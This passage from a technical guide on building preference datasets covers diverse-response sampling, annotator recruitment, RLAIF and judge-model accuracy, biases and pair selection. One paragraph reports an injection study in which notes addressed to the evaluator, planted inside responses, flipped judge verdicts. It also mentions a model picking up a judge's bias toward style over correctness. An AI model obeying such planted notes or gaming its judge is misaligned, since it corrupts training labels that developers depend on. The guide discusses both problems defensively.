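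In every country, people's positions spread widely around the middle. Almost all the models' English answers were in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people had positions within the range the models covered. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% is less solid than it sounds. Americans picked Llama's default answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random picking. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards one end of a dimension, which gave that end two of the four options. This is reasonable, but it removes evidence that many people are content with what models write. It also leaves only about three choices to determine an average American's position on each dimension, so someone who picked at random could easily land far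 from the middle. However, this noise doesn't explain why all the models ended up in the same corner.

On average, 15% of sets of four samples from one model contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, didn't reliably increase the range of values in the answers.

Drawing more samples is an expensive fix. If samples are independent and 15% of sets of four contain a traditional answer, each sample has about a 4% chance of being one. For a 60% chance of getting at least one, the number of samples *n* has to satisfy:

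$$1-(1-0.04)^n \ge 0.6$$

That takes 23 samples, and some prompts would probably need far more.

### One request for several answers

Community Alignment gets variety by asking for it. For the first turn of a conversation, the procedure is:

1. Llama-3.3-70B answers the prompt normally, with an instruction to be brief.
2. In a separate request, the same model writes three answers at once. The instruction asks for responses that "represent diverse values", makes each one complete in itself, and forbids openings such as "From Y perspective".
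3. The annotator sees all four answers and picks the best.

In later turns, all four answers come from the request for variety.

The single request matters because each answer then depends on the earlier ones, so an answer of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

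One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four ordinary samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked for variety, one answer defended taking a break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working on it for five minutes. Only the varied answers could let an annotator show whether they prefer a chat or encouragement to work.

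### What models learned from each kind of set

The researchers then tested whether variety helps training, using about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM. *MixDPO* (2026) lists three types of PRISM conversation (unguided, guided by values, and controversial), so many of these prompts should bring out differences in values.

For each prompt, Community Alignment compared three sets of candidate answers: four ordinary samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four varied answers from Llama. GPT-4o, rather than people, labelled the data by choosing the answer in each set that best expressed one particular value. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama expressed that value more strongly after imitation training and DPO than before, where 50% means no change.

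| Value the judge preferred | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Varied answers from one model did better than ordinary samples from 21 models. They did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of four training or prompting methods, two model sizes and four values. This is probably because ordinary samples often expressed a value to the same degree and the researchers broke ties at random, which made many of those labels noise.

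These percentages measure only how strongly the answers expressed a value. A model that brought tradition into every reply would score well but be tiresome to use. Training also had side effects. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained for self-expression, began counting or repeating itself until the researchers raised DPO's β to keep it closer to the starting model. With varied examples in its prompt, the smaller model opened an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". The instruction in this experiment didn't forbid such openings, and a team that copies the method should keep the line that forbids them.

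The evidence for the finished dataset, with its human labels, is weaker. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Community Alignment and compared its answers with national profiles from a separate survey of managers. The model's answers moved moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. The researchers were comparing Community Alignment with their own dataset, which did better.

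### 3,603 annotators and their own opinions

A labelling company recruited 3,603 annotators in the five survey countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. Picking one answer out of four yields three preference pairs, so 67 comparisons give about 200 pairs.

Unlike InstructGPT's detailed guide, Community Alignment's instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) likewise gave its 1,500 participants no definition of a good response. For the prompts annotators wrote themselves, Community Alignment followed PRISM's wording, which asks people to talk about something that matters to them or represents their values, such as work, religion or family.

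PRISM had one annotator per prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where they disagree.

The researchers couldn't check opinions against gold labels, so they used attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the other answers might be about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. These tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and anyone who failed two was removed. Auditors also read samples of the annotators' written reasons. The project removed more than 350 people in all.

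Even with Meta's budget, the annotators didn't match the intended population. The researchers wanted each country's annotators to resemble its users of generative AI, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions and written reasons were in English. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 people roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance education as well, and warn against treating this subset as fully representative.

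### Two groups and two candidate sets

Suppose 20 religious and 20 non-religious annotators judge answers to the user who is struggling with a loss. These invented results show what each kind of set can reveal:

| Set | Answer | Religious | Non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Secular comfort, short | 4 | 5 |
| | Secular comfort, suggests seeing friends | 6 | 5 |
| | Secular comfort, lists steps | 5 | 4 |
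| | Secular comfort, ends with a question | 5 | 6 |
| Varied | Comfort that draws on faith | 13 | 1 |
| | Secular comfort | 2 | 11 |
| | Practical steps only | 2 | 4 |
| | Mentions faith and friends, asks what helps | 3 | 4 |

With the uniform set, the two groups look the same. With the varied set, they clearly want different things. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their votes. For the faith-based answer against secular comfort, that gives:

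$$\ln\tfrac{13}{2} \approx 1.9, \qquad \ln\tfrac{1}{11} \approx -2.4, \qquad \ln\tfrac{14}{13} \approx 0.07$$

These are the values for the religious group, the non-religious group and everyone together. The uniform set contains no faith-based answer, so any reward for one would fit the set's labels equally well, however many people labelled the set. A reward model could learn the preference from other prompts, but only if their candidates included faith-based answers.

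The pooled figure shows that variety isn't enough by itself. A model trained on all 40 choices would learn that the two answers are about equally good, and a filter that treats disagreement as noise, like NVIDIA's, might discard the pair. The team has to decide how the model should handle the two preferences. It could ask users what would help, or follow what they have already said about themselves. A compromise answer might also suit most people, but first choices can't show that. The last answer got only seven votes, but a full ranking might show that it was everyone else's second choice.

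### What a few dozen annotators can show

A small team can copy the request for varied answers, the attention tests and the shared prompts. If 30 annotators each make 67 comparisons, the team gets about 2,000 comparisons, which yield about 6,000 pairs. In the request, it can replace "diverse values" with the difference it cares about. PrivacyAlign had few pairs in which the more informative response was better, and asking for one response that shares more and one that shares less might have produced more of them. Before paying anyone, the team should read about 50 sets of responses and count how many differ in the intended way.

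Keeping the model's default answer in each set is also worthwhile, because it shows how often people prefer what the model already writes and keeps at least one candidate on-policy.

With 30 annotators, the team can't claim to have measured what a population wants. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 50% on a shared prompt would have a margin of error of about 18 points. If the team splits them into two groups of 15, only differences of about 36 points or more can be distinguished from chance. The difference in the invented example is well above that, but most real differences are probably smaller. A few dozen recruits from one platform aren't a random sample, so the team should describe who they were and report the results only as those people's preferences.

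Agarwal and colleagues got around this by changing the question. For each comparison, they asked 31 to 40 people per country which response was more typical of values commonly held there. This makes it less important that each annotator be typical, but it measures what people believe about their compatriots, including their stereotypes.

The training data came from the answers of 2,000 people in representative surveys in 20 countries, which language models turned into about 500,000 preference pairs. A small team could also reuse survey answers and skip recruitment. The risk is that general attitudes don't predict what people want from a chatbot. The two value dimensions in Meta's study separate countries well in the World Values Survey, but Zhang and colleagues found that on everyday prompts the differences were within countries and hardly between them.

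### When variety wastes labels

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that similar answers are a problem for some tasks and desirable for others. Four answers to a multiplication problem should agree. If a team asks for answers that reflect diverse values, it will get the same result framed four ways, and the labels will record which framing annotators prefer. Worse, the model may vary the facts. For a prompt like "Who were the Normans?", which was in Meta's survey, most teams would rather have annotators compare accuracy.

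A team should therefore sort its prompts first. It can request varied responses for advice, recommendations and creative writing, and use ordinary samples that differ in quality for questions with one right answer. Counting different words is a poor way to check whether the responses vary. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation*, a vocabulary-based measure of variety had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human judgements, while judge models given the kind of variety each task required reached 0.93.

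### Whose preferences to sample

When groups disagree, a team needs enough labels from each. One way to save money is to have a model predict most of the choices and ask people for the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (*Who Should We Listen to More?*, October 2026) proposed a rule for deciding whom to ask about which pair.

The model to be trained reads a person's profile and predicts the probability *p* that they prefer the first response. Three other models make the same prediction, and their average is *q*. If *q* is right, the expected squared error of *p* is:

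$$s = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, *s* is 0.37. If both are 0.9, *s* is 0.09, so a human label for the first pair removes about four times as much error. The rule multiplies *s* by a fixed weight for people the project wants to prioritise, and by a second weight that is larger for people whose choices the data represents poorly. It picks the pair with the highest result, updates the second weight for that person, and repeats until the budget runs out.

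The researchers tested this with human labels for 20% of the pairs. The scores below are for one of their four main datasets. A score of 100 means that every label matches the person's preference with certainty. The priority group was a random tenth of the people.

| How the 20% were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No human labels* | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
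| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By the rule, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By the rule, extra weight for the priority group and the worst served | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The extra weight helped the priority group a lot and hurt everyone else only slightly. But doubling that group's weight without protecting the worst served gave it more than a third of the budget and lowered the scores for everyone and for the worst-served tenth.

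After DPO, the rule's labels gave 75 to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have given. Who had priority hardly affected the trained model and mattered less than choosing pairs that the model predicted badly. When Ding and colleagues tried four settings of the weights on two datasets, each score for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points.

These datasets used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, which may be easier to predict than those of real people. The rule also chooses from existing pairs, so it can't recover a preference that none of the candidates reflects.

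A small team could try a simpler version. Every annotator labels the same 30 varied pairs, a judge model predicts each person's choices from their profile, and the groups it predicts worst get more of the remaining budget. The team should check the attention tests first, because the judge model will also predict poorly for people who clicked at random.

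## Google's RLAIF study: a language model as the annotator

In most of the projects described so far, people chose the better response. A judge model can do this instead and label thousands of pairs in an afternoon. In 2023, Google tested whether models trained on such labels perform as well as models trained on human ones. The idea came from Anthropic, which had used a judge model to label one part of its training data a year earlier.

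### Written principles in place of an annotator's guide

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

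For each comparison, the researchers drew one principle at random and put it in a prompt with the conversation and two responses, marked A and B. The prompt ended with "The answer is:". They then used the probabilities the model assigned to A and B as the next word as a soft label. This produced 182,831 labels for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they kept 135,296 human comparisons. They named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

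Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. It also explained its objections to harmful requests, while the older assistant often gave canned refusals. But the comparison didn't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the instructions had changed too. Anthropic had told the human labelers only to pick the more harmful response, which rewarded evasive answers. For the final test, it told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones. Some of the improvement probably came from the better instructions rather than from the switch to AI labels.

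It does show a practical advantage of judge models. A team that changes what it wants can rewrite a principle and have the judge relabel all its pairs, while existing human labels still reflect the old guidelines.

The written principles had side effects too. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers about harmful topics. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They also found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle for every label.

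### How Google's judge labelled a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a judge model for all the labels. They tested this on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, using OpenAI's data, and helpful conversation and harmless conversation, both using Anthropic's. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, and they trained the smallest model in the same family.

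1. The prompt opens with instructions. A short version just asks which response is better. A detailed version for summaries also defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. It may then show a few examples with the correct label.
3. It gives the text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2.
4. If the researchers want the judge to reason first, the prompt asks it to explain which response is better. They add the explanation to the prompt before asking for a verdict.
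5. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or part of a word) and rescale them to add up to 1.
6. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results.

Suppose response A comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.70 and "2" a probability of 0.25. With response B first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.52 and "2" a probability of 0.44. The probability that A is better is then:

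$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.25} + \frac{0.44}{0.52+0.44}\right) \approx 0.60$$

The judge picked whichever response came first, but its preference was stronger when A came first, so the average still slightly favours A. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels like this one. Standard DPO needs one response in each pair labelled as chosen, so a team using it could label A as chosen, or drop pairs whose average is close to 0.5.

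Soft labels are harder to get from a judge that reasons first. The judge usually names a winner in its explanation, so its final probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the choice was difficult. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. Without the limit, the trained model's responses became more extreme. With the soft-label loss from the HelpSteer section, a target of 0.95 pulls the reward difference towards ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, while a target of 0.60 pulls it only to 0.4.

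### Agreement with human labels

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts and measured how often the judge picked the same response as the human annotator:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short instructions, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
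| Detailed instructions, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

No prompt was best for all three tasks, and most of the differences are small. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the margin of error is about 1.5 points. Some additions clearly lowered agreement on summaries. Adding eight examples to the detailed prompt reduced it to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 different explanations reduced it to between 72.8 and 76.2%. A team should test each addition on gold labels before keeping it.

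The size of the judge model affected agreement more than the prompt did. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the large PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the small one and 62.7% for the smallest.

The judge's 78% agreement with human annotators is close to the 73 to 77% that Lee and colleagues cite for agreement between people on these summaries. But the comparison favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been very confident, and those are presumably easier.

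Average agreement can also hide large differences between kinds of prompts. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label pairs of answers and checked 500 pairs from each main category against human judgements. ChatGPT agreed with the human judgements on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last of which is about chance level. It tended to favour detailed, well-styled answers over correct ones.

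To fix this, the researchers first had ChatGPT compare each response's final answer with a known correct one, and any correct response ranked above any incorrect one. ChatGPT then compared the reasoning only among the correct responses, and the researchers left pairs of incorrect ones out of training. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions.

### Models trained on each kind of label

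For its main result, the RLAIF study had people compare the trained models' responses without relying on either set of labels. The first four rows below show how often they preferred each trained model to the model before reinforcement learning. The last row shows the share of responses they considered harmless, which was 64% before reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
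|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful conversation | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful conversation, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons between the two models, people preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. Neither result differs significantly from an even split.

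The length correction matters because both kinds of training made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to over 160. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts a win from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The correction removed more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, whichever labels they had used.

Google's researchers also trained a model on labels from the smallest judge, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries. The trained model still beat the model before training 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's summary data contains about 92,000 comparisons, enough to average out a lot of random error. By the rough formula from the HelpSteer section, 3,000 labels with 78% accuracy are worth about 940 perfect ones, while the same number with 62.7%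 accuracy are worth only about 190. Both figures are probably too low, because the formula counts every disagreement with the human label as the judge's mistake. Even so, a small team with only a few thousand labels has much more reason to pay for a good judge.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels didn't predict which summaries people would prefer. The reward model trained on labels from the short prompt agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs, while the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning agreed on 74.2%. But people preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt version 59% of the time. This comparison covered only two models.

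Mixing human and AI labels worked no better than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

### How accurate judge models are now

Current models are far better judges. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested several on three benchmarks. In JudgeBench, the better response is usually the correct one. LLMBar tests whether judges notice which response follows the instructions. In RewardBench 2, judges must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing would score 25%.

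| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Jev 1.14, a decision model | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% |

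Reasoning helps most on questions with a right answer. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. However, each judgement took about two minutes on a laptop, so labelling 3,000 pairs in both orders would take about eight days.

Decision models such as Jev, a newer option, answer a fixed question about a text with a probability. They are fast and cheap because they don't write any text. This is much like step 5 of Google's procedure, but these models are built for it. Jev's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 4 to 9 for the judges that write text, so Jev's are suitable as soft labels.

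They also show which pairs need a better judge. When Subramanian had Jev or a similar model label every LLMBar pair and passed the 17% it was least certain about to Opus 5.5, accuracy was 91.7%, the same as for Opus alone. This worked less well on JudgeBench, where accuracy was 92.3% even with 60% of pairs going to Opus, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps with factual questions, as it did for ChatGPT in 2024. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short answer per prompt, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. On JudgeBench, Jev's accuracy rose from 82.3 to 91.4%, and Kev-4B, a weak decision model, rose from 66.6 to 88.0%. But on RewardBench 2, Jev's accuracy dropped from 81.7 to 75.4%, probably because many of those prompts have no single right answer, so a good response can differ from the reference. A mistake in the reference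 would also spoil every label for that prompt.

Unlike the pairs in these benchmarks, many pairs in a real project have no answer key. On 313 MT-Bench pairs where people had picked a winner, Haiku and GPT-5.6 each agreed with the human choice about 83% of the time. Their scores for single responses had a rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.44 with the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Noise in the human ratings lowers that correlation, but a judge that is very good at finding errors may still use different criteria for helpfulness than NVIDIA's annotators did.

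Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. Many of the disagreements were about whether to call a tie. When neither called a tie, the model and the speaker picked the same response 88 to 93% of the time.

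Human experts are still hard to replace when the right choice depends on knowledge or standards that the model judge lacks. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment decisions. The same applies on a smaller scale to any project with its own rules. PrivacyAlign's judges agreed more closely with the researchers when given what annotators had written, so they had been missing some information about people's views.

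### Why agreement among models proves little

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students and six models label the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses.

| Who agreed with whom | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 76.7–80.0% | 78.4% |
| Students with models | 74.3–90.3% | 82.9% |
| Models with each other | 89.6–96.0% | 92.7% |

The models agreed with the students at least as much as the students agreed with each other. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The models agreed even more with each other, but this is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

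If all the mistakes were independent, the first two rows of the table would fix the third. The agreement formula from the HelpSteer section extends to two annotators with different error rates, *a* and *b*:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + (1-2a)(1-2b)}{2}$$

If annotators make mistakes independently, 78.4% agreement between students implies that each was wrong on 12.3% of pairs, and 82.9% agreement between students and models implies that the models were wrong on about 6.3%. Two such models would agree on 88% of pairs, but the models agreed on almost 93%. The calculation is rough because the sample was small and students could call ties, but the extra agreement suggests that the models make some of the same mistakes or share tastes that the students don't.

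This would not be surprising, because language models learn from much of the same text and many developers train them on the output of other models. As with human annotators, a majority vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share. Using six judges also costs six times as much as using one.

The models also matched some students better than others, agreeing on average with one student on 87% of pairs and with another on 78%. A team whose standards are closer to the second student's would get a worse judge than the overall average suggests. The team should compare any judge with its own gold labels, separately for each type of prompt.

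### Biases and their remedies

Position bias is the easiest fault to measure. In the RLAIF study, the largest judge picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In those cases, the largest judge nearly always favoured the first response, while the smaller ones favoured the second. Strong judges are less biased now. In Subramanian's tests, swapping the order changed 8 to 13% of JudgeBench verdicts for the best decision models and 39% for the weakest. The remedy is to run every pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the team can average them, record a tie or ask a person.

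Judges also reward length and elaborate formatting. On RM-Bench, GPT-5.6's accuracy was 11 points lower when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. For Jev the drop was 13 points, and for the other decision models it was 15 to 33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of its four judges, and therefore recommends choosing a judge by its biases as well as its accuracy.

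Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't remove a judge's bias toward longer ones. A team can tell the judge to prefer the shorter response when two are equally good, as NVIDIA told its annotators. It should also count how often the longer response wins, both in the judge's labels and in the experts' gold labels. If the judge picks the longer response much more often than the experts do, the team can pair responses of similar length or review the pairs where the longer one won.

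A judge may also favour responses from its own model family, because they resemble what it would have written. This bias could have affected Jin and colleagues' dataset. GPT-4 labelled it, and one of the five candidates for each prompt was GPT-4's own response, so GPT-4 was judging its own work in four of every ten pairs. The bias can't affect a label if both responses come from the same model, as they do when a team samples both from its starting model. If the candidates come from different families, the judge should come from a family that wrote none of them. If it doesn't, the team can check whether the judge picks its own family's responses more often than people do.

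The final test can also be biased if the judge comes from the same model family as the annotator, because a model trained on the annotator's labels learns to produce answers that related models score highly. Jin and colleagues found weak evidence of this. They trained ten models with DPO on GPT-4's labels and ten matching ones on another AI-labelled dataset. The models trained on GPT-4's labels led by an average of 0.29 points when GPT-4o scored the answers, but by only 0.18 when DeepSeek-V3 did. Under DeepSeek-V3, the lead was smaller in all ten comparisons and reversed in two. Part of the difference arises because DeepSeek-V3's scores vary less.

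The remedy is to test with a judge from another model family, and preferably with people. Google's human evaluators preferred a conversation model to its earlier version 66% of the time, even though that earlier version had scored all the responses used to train it. A model can therefore improve even when its judge is closely related to it, but an independent test is needed to confirm the improvement.

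A model can learn a judge's habits from the labels alone. After Li and colleagues trained a model on ChatGPT's labels, people preferred its responses more often than before, but they found 11 fewer of the 240 test responses satisfactory, a drop of 4.6 percentage points. The model had learned ChatGPT's bias toward style over correctness. With labels based on checked answers, the number of satisfactory responses rose by five, which could be chance. Asking testers whether each response is good enough to use, as well as which one they prefer, would help a team catch this problem.

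Responses can contain instructions to the judge. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator in the worse response of each pair. The note reversed up to 2.3% of correct verdicts by the large commercial models, 0 to 49% of those by the decision models, and 77% of those by Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. A model rarely writes such notes by itself, but they can appear when a user's prompt includes text from the web, so it's worth searching the candidate responses for them.

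### Verdicts, scores and checklists

A judge can compare two responses directly, score each one separately or answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each. The number of requests differs a lot if there are more than two candidates. For four responses to one prompt:

| Method | Requests to the judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair in both orders | 12 | Position bias |
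| Separate scores | 4 | Many tied scores |
| Checklist | 4, and one to write the questions | Gives little weight to whatever the questions miss |

Jin and colleagues chose comparisons because, in early trials, scoring responses separately often gave similar ones the same score. Lee and colleagues avoided most ties by asking the judge for a score from 1 to 10, reading the probability it gave each number, and taking the weighted average. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4, while a response with the probabilities reversed gets 7.6. The researchers used these scores directly as the reward, so they didn't need a preference dataset. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on the same judge's comparisons 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

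Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive or wordy prose is also less likely to sway separate scores than direct comparisons. It makes sense to use separate scores to sort many candidates and direct comparisons to decide the close cases.

Subramanian used a checklist with six general questions for each response, on correctness, the final answer, following instructions, completeness, focus and refusal. Haiku 5.5 then wrote three to six more for each prompt. On LLMBar, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points. The five strongest gained almost nothing, and on JudgeBench Jev's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.1%. With a strong judge, a checklist is mostly useful for finding out why a response lost.

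Any method with several criteria also needs a rule for combining them. *TaP* uses both comparison and scoring. It shows the judge both responses, asks for scores on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and averages the four with equal weights. A response with scores of 9, 9, 6 and 6 averages 7.5, while one with 9, 5, 9 and 9 averages 8. The less correct response wins because it is clearer and more complete. Jin and colleagues accept equal weights for a general assistant but note that correctness might come first for a medical one. A small team can prioritize some criteria over others by giving the judge the order of priorities from its annotators' guide.

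For a project of a few thousand pairs, a good default is to have a strong reasoning model follow that guide and compare each pair of responses in both orders. For prompts with one right answer, it is worth giving the model a reference answer too.

### Terms of service

Labels from a commercial judge model are outputs of the provider's service, so the provider's terms cover them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had clauses that forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. It is less clear how these clauses apply to preference labels. A cooking assistant barely competes with a general chatbot, and a label that says "A is better" transfers much less of the provider's model than a full answer would. But a team that plans to sell its model or publish the dataset shouldn't rely on its own reading of the terms.

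A provider's terms change, and they can differ between a consumer subscription and a business account. The team should read the terms for its own account before it starts labelling and keep a dated copy. If its use might count as competing with the provider, it should ask the provider in writing. The terms may also restrict the use of reference answers and candidate responses from a commercial model.

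If the team uses an open model as the judge and runs it on its own machines, it avoids the provider's terms, though the model's licence may have other conditions. Users' prompts also stay on the team's computers, and the team can use the same version for the whole project.

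## ActiveUltraFeedback: choosing which two responses to label

The baseline is to pick two of a prompt's candidate responses at random and have a person or a judge model compare them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested eight alternatives on the same prompts, and the best more than doubled a model's gain from DPO. Two other papers from 2026 seem to contradict this. In one, random choice did just as well, and the other recommends nearly the opposite pairs.

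### The 2023 starting point

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a dataset of 63,967 prompts, without human annotators. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for each score. In the standard version of the method, the response with the highest average score becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

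The pool included several sizes of the same model families because, if one family had written all the good responses, a reward model could have learned to recognise that family's style instead of quality.

Scoring four qualities separately may have helped a little. On one test set, a reward model trained on those scores predicted people's choices 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a model trained on a single overall score. The two models did about equally well on three other test sets. GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it scored the separate qualities but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the improvement could come from that difference instead.

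### Thirty responses and one pair

The recipe pays for four judgements per prompt and uses two responses. Melikidze and colleagues wanted to find a good pair with only two judgements. Their pipeline works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. A predictor estimates a score for every response and how uncertain that estimate is.
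3. A rule uses these estimates to pick two responses.
4. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, scores the two, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response.
5. The researchers retrain the predictor on the pairs collected so far and move to the next batch.

This is a form of active learning, in which the labels collected so far help determine what to label next. The predictor is an existing reward model, kept fixed, with 20 small networks on top that each output a score. The small networks start from different random values, so their scores tend to differ more on unfamiliar kinds of response. The average of the 20 scores is the predicted score *r*, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty *u*. The plausible range for a score is *r* ± β*u*, where β is 1 or 2 and is unrelated to the β in DPO.

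The judge did not reason before scoring. In a trial, it scored the preferred response higher in 76.7% of pairs without reasoning and 73.5% with reasoning. But the reasoning judge tied on 11.3% of pairs, and ties counted as misses. When ties are excluded, it scored the preferred response higher 83% of the time, so the drop isn't good evidence against reasoning. Reasoning did make the judge about 15 times slower.

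### The rules

| Rule | How it picks the pair | Responses judged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4 |
| Best against worst | The highest and lowest scores among all 30 | 30 |
| Most uncertain | The two responses whose comparison is hardest to predict | 2 |
| Two likely winners | Two responses that could each be the best | 2 |
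| DRTS | A likely best response and a likely worst one | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | The two responses with the largest plausible gap | 2 |

ActiveUltraFeedback introduces the last two rules. DRTS (double reverse Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. The "two likely winners" rule picks the response with the highest score both times, and draws again if it gets the same response twice.

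The most-uncertain rule and DeltaUCB use the Bradley-Terry formula. The highest and lowest plausible probabilities that response 1 beats response 2 are:

$$P_{\max} = \sigma\big((r_1+\beta u_1)-(r_2-\beta u_2)\big), \qquad P_{\min} = \sigma\big((r_1-\beta u_1)-(r_2+\beta u_2)\big)$$

The most-uncertain rule picks the pair with the largest difference between the two. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest *P*<sub>max</sub>, which is usually the response whose range has the highest top and the response whose range has the lowest bottom.

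### One prompt through three rules

Suppose a prompt has four candidates with these invented estimates, and β is 1:

| Response | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | -0.8 to 1.2 |
| D | -1.0 | 0.4 | -1.4 to -0.6 |

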